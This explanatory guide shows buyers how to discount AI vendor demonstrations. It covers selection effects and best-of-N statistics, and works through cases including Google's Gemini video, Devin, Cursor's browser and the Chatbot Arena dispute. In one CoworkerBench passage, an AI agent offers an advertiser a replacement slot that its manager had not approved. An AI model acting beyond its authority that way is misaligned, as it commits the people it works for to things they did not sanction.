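# Judging AI systems from vendor demonstrations

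## What a vendor demonstration can and cannot show

In a vendor demonstration, the vendor presents an artificial intelligence (AI) system and controls some or all of the tasks, the setup and the attempts shown. The demonstration may be a video, a live session, a page of sample outputs, or a table of scores from tests that the vendor ran. Buyers often first see a system this way, as do the regulators who must decide what it may be used for.

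Many of these buyers are spending ahead of their results. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 85% of functional leaders planned to raise their AI spending this year, while only 22% of organizations had spread AI across several business units or put it first in how they work. Sweeney also reports Gartner's warning about "agent washing", the relabelling of older chatbots and automation tools as AI agents. An agent carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering questions. A polished five-minute demonstration may not be enough for a buyer to tell an agent from a relabelled tool.

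A buyer needs to know how often the system will succeed on the buyer's own tasks, in the buyer's own conditions, and at what cost. A regulator needs to know the same for the public's tasks, and also what happens when the system fails. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives the general form of a capability claim: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Tao was writing about research mathematics, but a buyer needs each "some" filled in too. "Our system reads invoices" specifies only the task. A more useful claim is "At 40 cents each, with a clerk checking the doubtful ones, it enters 97 of every 100 of your invoices correctly", which also gives the expense, the supervision and the success rate. Tao complains that AI developers often don't disclose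 the number of attempts, the human help or the computing cost, and that "successes are announced and failures are not".

### "Can it ever?" and "How often?"

People who watch a demonstration tend to confuse whether the system can do a task with how often it will do it for the buyer. A single checked success shows that the system can do the task, however many earlier attempts failed. But nobody can work out how often it will succeed for the buyer from successes alone.

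Computer-checked mathematics is a clear example of how a demonstration can show that an AI system can ever do a task. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Its users share a library of definitions and results, Mathlib, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how each addition makes later work faster. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had made the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent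 checkers accept the proof. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs one round of this work, in which Lean's kernel checked all 175,187 modules and rejected none.

Curation, the choosing of what to show because it looks good, does no harm here because failed attempts, however many, don't weaken the proof. Howlett reported in August, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude had already tried the problem and failed.

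The certificate covers only the statement and the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays an account from *Quanta Magazine* of months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof therefore shows that Claude can produce such a proof with a specialist guiding it for months, but not whether it could do so alone or how well it would do on the next conjecture.

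Few purchases come with an automatic checker like Lean. A success counts only if it has been checked and would be hard to achieve by luck. Random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. Failures can also look like successes. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents through a simulated working day on 100 office tasks, with other language models playing the colleagues. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a TV station that has to drop a local show for a network broadcast. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, updates the listings and keeps the newsroom informed, but in two runs out of three it also offers an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager has not approved. A casual viewer could easily miss that mistake. When five models graded runs without the benchmark's list of checks, four of them missed more than half of the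 failures.

Over the whole benchmark, that agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. It solved 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. A buyer who gets one try per task should care about the 68.2% and the 50.0%, because the 84.0% measures only whether the agent can succeed at all. On 34% of tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a vendor with three tries could have filmed a successful run on any of them.

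If every task had carried the same 68.2% chance, the agent would have solved about 97% of them at least once and only 32% every time. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always gets some tasks right and nearly never gets others right. The average should therefore give little reassurance to a buyer whose work consists of the hard kind. The 68.2% is also not a forecast for ordinary office work, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development.

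Other kinds of work show the same gap. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that operates ordinary software solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% all ten times. Better models may not close the gap quickly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) compared 15 models and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

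### Three statistical terms

A system's success rate is the share of tasks from a stated population that it completes under stated conditions. If a firm wants software to enter its supplier invoices, and the system on offer would enter 70 of every 100 correctly, the system's success rate is 70%. The rate changes with a different population, such as handwritten invoices only, or different conditions, such as having no clerk to help.

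The firm does not know that the system's true success rate is 70%, so it tries the system on 20 invoices drawn at random. Such a sample would average 14 successes, but the firm could well get 12 or 16 by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This comes to about 10 percentage points for 20 invoices and about 5 for 80, so halving the error takes four times as many invoices.

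If the vendor instead runs the test until it has five clean successes and shows only those, the result is a selected sample, one in which the outcomes helped determine which attempts were included. A system with a 95% success rate would need five or six tries, on average, to get five successes, and a system with a 30% rate would need about 17, but the viewer would see five out of five in both cases. If the firm had drawn five invoices at random, five successes would have been strong evidence of a success rate above 30%, because a 30% system manages that only about once in 400 times. The standard error doesn't apply to the vendor's five, because it measures chance variation in random draws and these weren't drawn at random.

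### Where the favourable gap enters

Four things can make a demonstration look better than the service the buyer later gets, and only one of them is inherently deceptive.

Staging, which is closely related to agent washing, means presenting a system as doing something it did not do in the way shown. For example, a vendor might film a "fully automatic" booking assistant while an employee in the next room types the difficult replies. If the vendor discloses the arrangement, the film is only an illustration, so arguments about staging, such as the one over Google's 2023 video of its Gemini model, tend to be about how clear the disclosure was.

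Choosing which tasks to demonstrate is ordinary salesmanship. For example, a vendor might demonstrate its translation system on business letters because it knows the system garbles contracts. The demonstration becomes deceptive when the vendor calls the letters typical of everything the system handles.

The effect can be large even where nobody has hidden anything. OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, 2026. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, these covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had faced, or 9%. Full solutions make up 63% of the 372, so on a stricter definition of success the rate is nearer 6%. That is an astonishing rate for major open problems, but a reader who saw only the published results could not have guessed it. Repeated tries explain little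 of the gap here, because most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost per published result was about eleven times that.

It is much harder for a vendor to cherry-pick a task that outsiders named beforehand. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the difference between this result and earlier ones. Yudkowsky says people could reasonably ask whether the earlier results were on famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance.

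A vendor can choose among attempts at the same task, for example, by running one prompt forty times and posting the only good video. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on real AI research tasks beat the baseline it was given in 1 of 15 full runs. A vendor could show only that run, and the video would be genuine. Most people would call this salesmanship, as with a photographer's portfolio, unless the vendor said or implied that it was the first try. The same selection can happen without anyone intending it, when a dozen teams each try something once and only the team that got lucky posts its result.

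The last gap between a demonstration and later performance comes from how the buyer chooses. Suppose a hospital watches demonstrations from six honest vendors and buys the system that looks best. That system probably did better than usual that day, so the hospital should expect to be somewhat disappointed. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner has often overpaid. Stricter honesty from vendors would not prevent it, because the hospital is picking the highest of several noisy impressions.

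### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations are still useful. One takes half an hour of a manager's time, while a proper test takes days or weeks. A demonstration shows what a product is for, which a specification often fails to do, so a buyer can rule out a product that plainly does something other than what they need. A failure in a demonstration is also stronger evidence than a success, since the vendor was free to pick something that works.

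Demonstrations can also reveal abilities that nobody had thought to test. Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis produced a large advance on a related problem. A test that gave credit only for a proof of the hypothesis would have scored the attempt as zero. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* describes how the mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed the advance by another method and took it further.

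The usual mistake is to assume that a product is nearly finished because its demonstration was genuine. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close, but it took many more years. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February, across six US metropolitan areas, and the company reported 270 million autonomous miles in a September post. In Karpathy's account, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. A firm that processes 10,000 invoices a year would have 1,000 wrong entries at 90% accuracy, 100 at 99% and 10 at 99.9%. Karpathy still calls demonstrations "encouraging",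 and rates them a little higher when the viewer can interact with the system.

A buyer impressed by a demonstration should first establish what the vendor actually showed, because discounting a staged result is wasted effort. The buyer should then discount the demonstrated success rate to account for the attempts left out and for the buyer's own habit of picking the most impressive vendor. If the discounted rate would not justify the price, the buyer can stop there and save the cost of a test. Otherwise, the buyer should test the system repeatedly on tasks from the buyer's own work that the vendor has not seen, since a single run cannot distinguish a reliable system from a lucky one. The buyer should decide only after testing, by weighing the measured success rate against the price and the cost of each failure.

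## Establishing what was actually shown

A buyer's easiest first step is to ask the vendor how it made the demonstration. Mathematicians have worked out much of what to ask, because AI companies keep announcing results to them. In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most of the evidence on AI and mathematics did not come from controlled scientific conditions, and that the AI industry benefits financially from achievements that are easy to quote.

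In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom sort Tao's complaint into four shortcomings. Two are the unreported failures, which leave "a numerator without a denominator", and the undisclosed costs. Another is human scaffolding, which is guidance from people who know the subject and may have steered the system towards the answer. The last is contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a system's training or tuning data. In mathematics, contamination is a matter of degree, because a model may simply reproduce a published solution or may combine published techniques in a way that counts as real research.

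Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, add a fifth shortcoming. Nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so readers can't tell when AI first became able to solve them or which current model solves them best.

### The Erdős problems with the failures counted

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems of very uneven difficulty. Early in 2026, Neel Somani used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one of them, and Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported this result alongside a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had recorded AI attempts on Erdős problems, including failures. One to two percent of the attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

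Tao was still cautious in April, when Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted him on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

The one to two percent rate dates from early 2026 and comes mostly from a single model. By October, OpenAI's newer model had results on 9% of its problems. The two sets of problems differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but the older rate is out of date.

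The database also shows how loosely people can use "solved". On its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that the model produced a text claiming a solution. Reviewers can then label the attempt "incorrect", a "technicality" if it answers the wording of the problem but misses its intent, or "known" if it repeats an existing result. Only "accepted" means that someone has verified the solution.

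### Eight questions for the vendor

Tao was writing about proofs, which a reader can check no matter how they were produced. With a product demonstration, a buyer also needs to ask whether it was edited, who judged the result and whether anyone can reproduce it. A buyer can send all eight questions below in one email, and should ask for answers about the particular demonstration, not the product in general.

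1. Who chose the task, and when? If the vendor chose it, a success shows that the system can do that task and perhaps little else. A task that the buyer named on the day is better evidence about the buyer's work. The buyer should also ask whether the system had met the task, or a close relative, in training or tuning, because it may have been recalling an answer.

2. How many attempts did the vendor make? The attempt count is the number of tries from which the vendor chose what it showed, including those nobody else saw. Rehearsals and abandoned prompts belong in it. The higher the count, the more the buyer should discount the result. Adamczewski and Bloom set a good example in their own test, where they report extra attempts and the cost of them separately from the main score.

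3. What did the vendor edit? Cutting out the waiting does little harm if the vendor states the real time. Replacing the inputs is much worse, because the viewer then sees a product that does not exist. An unedited recording, or a log of everything that went into the system and came out, settles the matter.

4. What did people do? They may have written detailed instructions beforehand, corrected the system midway or tidied up its output. Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 customer requests a week, and a person has to step in on one in ten for ten minutes. The agent may still be worth buying, but the buyer must also pay for about 17 hours of staff time every week.

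5. Which version ran, and in what test setup? The test setup is the tools, instructions, time, money and human help that a system gets. If the contract covers a cheaper model, or leaves out a tool that the vendor used on the day, the buyer has watched a different product. A comparison with a rival means little unless both systems had the same tasks and the same setup.

6. What did it cost? The useful figure is the total for all attempts, with staff time included, divided by the number of usable results. An expensive success is still a success, and a research laboratory may be glad of it. A law firm that can have a person review a contract for $60 has no use for a system that does it for $90.

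7. Who judged success, and by what rule? The judge may be the vendor's own employee, an outside expert, an automatic check or another AI model. If nobody wrote the rule down before the attempt, a near miss can easily pass as a success.

8. Can someone else run it again? Replication means getting the result again, in fresh runs or by a different tester. A buyer who can rerun the demonstration can check several of the vendor's other answers directly. Otherwise the buyer has to take the vendor's word for them.

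### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google released a demonstration video of its new model, Gemini. In the video, Gemini seems to watch, listen and reply in real time as a person talks to it, holds up objects and performs a trick with three cups and a ball. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had made the video by giving the model still frames and typed prompts, so Gemini was not responding to voice or video (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

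Google changed much more than the speed. In the video, the person squeezes a rubber duck and remarks on the squeak, and Gemini works out what the duck is made of. Google actually showed the model a still picture and typed in that the duck squeaked. For the cup trick, Google told the model where the ball was and then showed it images of the swaps. In another scene, the person lays down a world map and asks for a game idea, and Gemini seems to invent one in which it gives clues to a country. The user had already given the model the rules of that game, along with examples of a right and a wrong answer.

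Google replied that the video showed real prompts and outputs and was meant to show the range of Gemini's abilities and inspire developers. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" and said that Google had shortened parts for brevity (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). From the start, the video's description had mentioned the faster responses, and a blog post published at the same time had explained how Google made the video.

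The video is a case of staging, even if all the outputs were genuine, because in the map scene the viewer hears one request while the model had received another. Google's reply doesn't address this difference. A shop that wanted an assistant to watch a counter and talk to customers would not have learned whether Gemini could follow live video. It would have learned that Gemini could reason about pictures when someone typed in the context, which was useful but less relevant to its needs. The buyer could have found out what the vendor had edited from the blog post, without asking.

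### Devin's freelance job

The start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent, in March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, "and it could do those too!" In the accompanying video, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer-vision model, then compiles a report.

In the demonstration, Devin did something other than what the client had asked for. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the posting, in which the client wanted to run the models in a particular code repository and asked for "detailed instructions" for doing so on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the posting, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to figure things out. Devin did find and fix an error, but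 in a file it had created itself. The work took many hours, whereas the host of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs answered the client's real request in about 30 minutes.

Cognition also appears to have searched for a suitable job, since one critic noticed the words "road damage" in the search box. 80 Level fairly points out that companies often choose their examples for promotional material.

Carl Brown, the host of Internet of Bugs, found what Devin had done "kind of impressive", but said the claim that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work was "just a lie". Tangermann reports both remarks in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*. Neither that article nor 80 Level's includes a reply from Cognition.

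Cognition's launch post also contained much better evidence than the Upwork video. The company had run Devin on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, and Devin had resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of them without help. The previous best unassisted system had resolved 1.96%. Devin was therefore a large advance, but it still failed about six times in seven. The research lab Answer.AI later used Devin for a month and counted three successes in 20 tasks.

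### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, published a post on January 14, 2026 about running many coding agents at once for long periods. The agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and written over a million lines of code. Cursor showed a video of the browser's screen and linked to the code.

Two days later an outside developer tried to compile that code into a program a computer can run, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. The developer then checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly, according to embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*.

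Cursor had described the project as an experiment to find out how far agents could get with work that takes human teams months. It wrote of "meaningful progress" and how hard browsers are to build. As embedding-shapes concedes, Cursor never said the browser worked. The complaint is that the pictures and wording suggested a working prototype, while Cursor named no version of the code that a reader could use to reproduce the pictures.

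The compiler errors don't prove that the pictures were fake. Cursor may have had a working copy that never reached the public code, and a test on January 16 can't cover later versions. The errors do show that a million lines of code and a week of running time measure effort rather than success. Cursor's post didn't define success. The developer proposed a modest standard, that the browser should compile and display a very simple web page.

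Cursor deserves some credit here, because it published the code. That is why an outsider could find the problem within two days.

### Why a flawed demonstration doesn't refute the capability

In all three cases, the critics showed that the evidence was weaker than it looked, but not that such systems were impossible or even far off.

In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, used Devin to break the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number. These are large numbers, each the product of two primes, used to gauge the strength of a common kind of encryption. Lu factored an 862-bit number, beating the 829-bit record set in 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that sixteen days later a researcher at Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude and idle graphics processors.

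Nobody has to trust Cognition about the factors because, as Scientific American pointed out, anyone can confirm Lu's result by dividing the challenge number by the 130-digit factor he gave. But this check doesn't show who did the work. The same early article said that Lu had apparently used no AI, while noting conflicting reports from Devin itself, and later accounts credit Devin. Even when a result is certainly correct, a buyer still has to ask how the work was divided between people and the AI.

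Cursor's broader claim that agents can make real progress on very large programs has also fared better than its browser did. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. A company that ruled out coding agents in January because of Cursor's compiler errors would have needed to reconsider by the summer.

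A buyer who learns that a demonstration was staged should disregard it and return to what they believed before seeing it. They also have good reason to check that vendor's next claim more carefully. But the staging is weak grounds for assuming that the product fails, and even weaker grounds for assuming that next year's version will.

### Two claims from November 2026

The same questions apply to claims that involve no trickery. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment. Leading models had scored under 1% when the test came out in March. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, verified the score, so the buyer knows who judged success. But Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* as saying the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.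 On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

Both scores are real. The 100% shows what the model can do in a setup adapted to it, and the 70.3% shows how it does in the setup that ARC Prize uses for every model. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is 21 points below OpenAI's 100% for Astra but almost nine points above Astra's score on the same setup. Before relying on the higher score, a buyer should ask what the adaptation consisted of, whether customers can have it, and whether it helps on work unlike the test.

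The other claim comes from *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, in which Google DeepMind reported on November 10 that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The company called this a proof of concept. The result deserves attention because a working production line is more demanding than a laboratory. A factory owner who wants to know what the 96% would mean in another plant should look for the following in the announcement and any technical report, and ask the vendor for whatever is missing.

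The first thing to establish is the number of trials, because a 96% success rate could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. The standard error is about 4 percentage points with 25 trials and 0.6 with 1,000. The owner also needs to know whether the vendor reported all the trials or only the best session.

The 96% success rate also depends on what counted as one success. If it was one part correctly placed, and a box holds ten parts, the robot would fill only about 66% of boxes without a mistake (0.96^10, assuming independent errors), compared with 96% if it was a whole box. The definition of success should also cover whether a part counted if the robot dropped it and picked it up again, and whether the robot had to keep pace with the line.

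The owner should ask who selected the parts and how long engineers spent preparing the robot for them. A robot that needs weeks of tuning for every new part suits a plant that rarely changes its products. The owner should also ask whether anyone steered the robot remotely, reset it or cleared up after it. At 1,000 picks a shift, a 96% success rate leaves 40 failures, which cost much more if each one stops the line than if the robot just drops a screw.

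Finally, the owner needs to know what the robot and its upkeep cost, which model version ran, and when both the robot and that version will be on sale. If the owner can bring a crate of their own parts to Google DeepMind or Mercedes-Benz and watch an ordinary shift, they would get answers to more of these questions than from another video.

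## Discounting the best of many attempts

Even if a vendor answers all eight questions honestly, the buyer may still need to calculate how far to discount the result. Suppose the clip is genuine and unedited and nobody helped the system, but the vendor made 20 attempts and showed the one that worked. This is best-of-N selection, which means making N attempts or variants and reporting only the best. The discount is large for a single success and much smaller for a score on a long test.

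### One success from N attempts

A system with success rate *p* fails a single attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, the system fails all N with probability (1 − *p*)^N. The chance that the vendor has at least one success to show is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

If a poor system succeeds 10% of the time and a good one 90%, a success on a single attempt favours the good system by 9 to 1 (0.9 against 0.1). Over 20 attempts, the good system is practically certain to succeed at least once, but the poor one also does so 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 = 0.878). A success picked from 20 attempts therefore favours the good system by only about 1.14 to 1 (1/0.878).

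The buyer multiplies these odds by the odds they held before the demonstration. A buyer who thinks that one in four products of this kind is good and the rest are poor starts with odds of 1 to 3. A success on the vendor's only attempt raises the chance that this product is good from 25% to 75%. A success picked from 20 attempts raises it to about 27.5%.

Real systems can fall between good and poor, so the buyer may prefer to start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. These rates average 0.50. After a demonstration, the buyer weights each rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced that demonstration.

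For one honest trial, the weight is *p* itself. The new average is the integral of *p*² divided by the integral of *p*, or (1/3)/(1/2), which is 0.67. For the best of N, the weight is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. The weights add up to N/(N + 1), and the rates multiplied by their weights add up to 1/2 − 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives

expected success rate = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 2)).

| Attempts (N) | Chance that a 10% system has a success to show | Odds favouring a 90% system over a 10% system | Expected success rate |
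|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.14 to 1 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 1.01 to 1 | 0.51 |

After the best of 20, the buyer is almost back at 0.50, as if they had not watched.

These figures apply when the buyer knows how many attempts the vendor made but not how the others went. If the vendor adds that the other 19 failed, the same starting point gives an expected success rate of 2/22, or 9%. So a vendor who discloses only the number of attempts has left out the more useful figure, the number of successes.

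Showing several successes helps, but less than it seems. Suppose the vendor shows five successful clips picked from 20 attempts. A system that succeeds 10% of the time would get at least five successes in 20 attempts only about 4% of the time, so the buyer can more or less rule it out. But a 50% system would do so more than 99% of the time, so the buyer can't use the clips to tell it from a 90% system. If the vendor had run only five trials and all had succeeded, the result would have favoured the 90% system over the 50% one by about 19 to 1.

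### When the buyer doesn't know N, or the attempts are alike

Often the vendor won't give an attempt count or didn't keep one, but the buyer can average over the plausible values. If 1, 5 and 20 attempts seem equally likely, a 90% system would have a success to show about 97% of the time and a 10% system about 46% of the time. The odds are about 2.1 to 1 and the expected success rate is 0.57, much the same as if the buyer knew N was 5. This assumes the vendor shows a success whenever it has one and otherwise shows nothing.

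A buyer can roughly estimate how many attempts a vendor made from the time and money each one takes. A model can draft an email in seconds for very little money, so the buyer should assume dozens of attempts. A robot that needs a day of preparation for each run has probably had far fewer. But even seven attempts are enough to weaken the evidence from 9 to 1 odds to below 2 to 1.

The formula also assumes independence, and repeated attempts at one task are rarely independent. On CoworkerBench's office tasks, for example, the best agent failed 31.8% of tasks on a single run and solved 84% at least once in three runs. Solving 1 − 0.318^N = 0.84 gives N of about 1.6, so the three runs were only as likely to produce a success to select as about 1.6 independent runs.

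In the extreme case, a system either always or never solves a given task. Twenty tries at that task are then no better for the vendor than one, and a success favours the good system by the full 9 to 1. This holds only if somebody else chose the task. A vendor who tries 20 different tasks and shows the one that worked gets nearly the full benefit of selection, so a buyer who can limit only one kind of choice should usually not let the vendor choose the task.

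### The best of N scores

Vendors also report scores, which vary by chance, so choosing the highest of several can inflate the result. Suppose a vendor builds several versions of a system, all of which would get 80% right in the long run, and tests each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so one version may score 76% and another 84% by luck, and the vendor reports the highest score.

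With two versions, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is right on the whole, and the expected gap between two independent scores of this kind is 1.13 standard errors, so reporting the higher one adds about 0.56 standard errors. For larger N there is no such shortcut. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, the expected maximum, in standard errors above the true score, is

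∫ *x* · N · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(N − 1) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of it that lies below *x*. A computer gives 1.16 for N = 5, 1.54 for N = 10, 1.87 for N = 20 and 2.25 for N = 50.

On the 100-item test, the best of ten equal versions should therefore score about 86.2% and the best of 20 about 87.5%, though each version's true accuracy is 80%. A buyer who learns that a reported 87% was the best of 20 should expect accuracy close to 80%.

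A longer test largely removes this problem for scores, but not for a single filmed success. With 400 items, the standard error is 2 points and the best of 20 attempts gains 3.7 points. With 10,000 items, it gains only 0.7. The size of the test matters more to a score than the number of attempts, because doubling the attempts from 10 to 20 adds only a third of a standard error.

Subtracting the whole gain is right only if the versions are equally good and their errors are independent. If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real, and the full discount subtracts too much. It also subtracts too much when all the versions take the same 100 items, because a lucky set of items raises every version's score together and leaves smaller differences between versions to select from. AI researchers and the organisers of a well-known ranking argued over these points in 2025.

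### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at θ*i*/(θ*i* + θ*j*). On the site's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

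Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. As *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out, this version was optimized for conversation and was not the one people could download. The Arena's organisers, then called LMArena, added the downloadable version to the ranking, and by April 12 it stood 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The same article warns that the differences between models are often marginal, so the gap of 30 places may reflect a smaller difference in score than it suggests.

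Willison also quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests so that people could judge for themselves.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that other companies had also tested private variants on the site. They had sampled the site's contests from January to March and identified unnamed models by their answers about who had trained them. They found 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main ranking, the start-up Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. A company could see the scores of its private variants and then publish only the one it preferred.

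Singh and colleagues could not see what Meta's variants had scored, so they ran their own experiment with models from Cohere, an AI company that also competes on the Arena. They entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

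The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, so their ranges overlap widely. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between two equal models is not unusual. Entering a model twice and keeping the better score would raise its score by about 6 points on average (0.56 × 11), not 17. The ranges for the two different variants overlap only slightly. Their 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

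The researchers simulated larger numbers of variants, and the second version of their paper gives two figures for the gain. It is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. These can't both describe the same simulation, since testing 10 variants can't produce a larger gain than testing 20 from the same family. The 50-point figure is the one to use because the appendix explains how it arises. The organisers criticised a 100-point claim in the paper's first version, so the figure in the box looks like a leftover from that version.

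#### What the organisers replied

LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it would disappear as new votes came in. It added that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. It also argued that if a company uses the Arena to find its best model and then releases that model, the public gets a better model.

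Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes chance error with real differences between variants, and that its result depends entirely on how large the researchers assumed those differences to be. In response to a complaint that the original simulation did not generate votes and score them as the Arena does, the researchers revised it to do so. They still have to assume how much the variants differ.

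The researchers and the organisers disagree less about luck than the headlines suggested. The researchers' formula gives a score based on *n* votes a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. They calculate that choosing the best of 50 identical variants adds 17.7 points. But they multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N), which is an upper limit on the expected maximum. The exact multiplier for 50 variants is 2.25, which gives a gain of about 14 points. That is close to the organisers' 11, and a model with a 14-point lead wins only about 52% of votes.

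Gains are larger when the variants really differ. The appendix gives an example where the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and estimates the gain from picking the best of 50 at about 56 points. With the exact multiplier, the gain is about 47. Real differences account for 400 parts in 440 of the variance in measured scores and chance for the other 40, so about 43 of the 47 points are real quality and 4 are luck. On the paper's own assumptions, then, the organisers are right that the winner's gain comes mostly from being a better model, at least as judged by Arena voters.

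This doesn't fully answer the complaint. Singh and colleagues established that the ranking compared the variant one company had picked from 27 with another company's only entry, and that readers had no way of knowing this. A company whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival this way. Singh and colleagues did not establish how many points Meta gained. The organisers established that luck is a small part of the gain once thousands of people have voted, but this defence applies only if the company releases the variant that won. With Llama 4, Meta released a different one, and correcting the score for the number of attempts would not have fixed that. A variant chosen to please voters may also be no better at the buyer's work, which is a reason for caution even when the score is accurate.

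#### What the Arena changed

The organisers had promised to mark some scores as provisional, and on September 18, 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that the site had first tested anonymously. The tag stays until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. This deals with luck in choosing which model to release, because the fresh votes are cast after that choice and cannot have influenced it.

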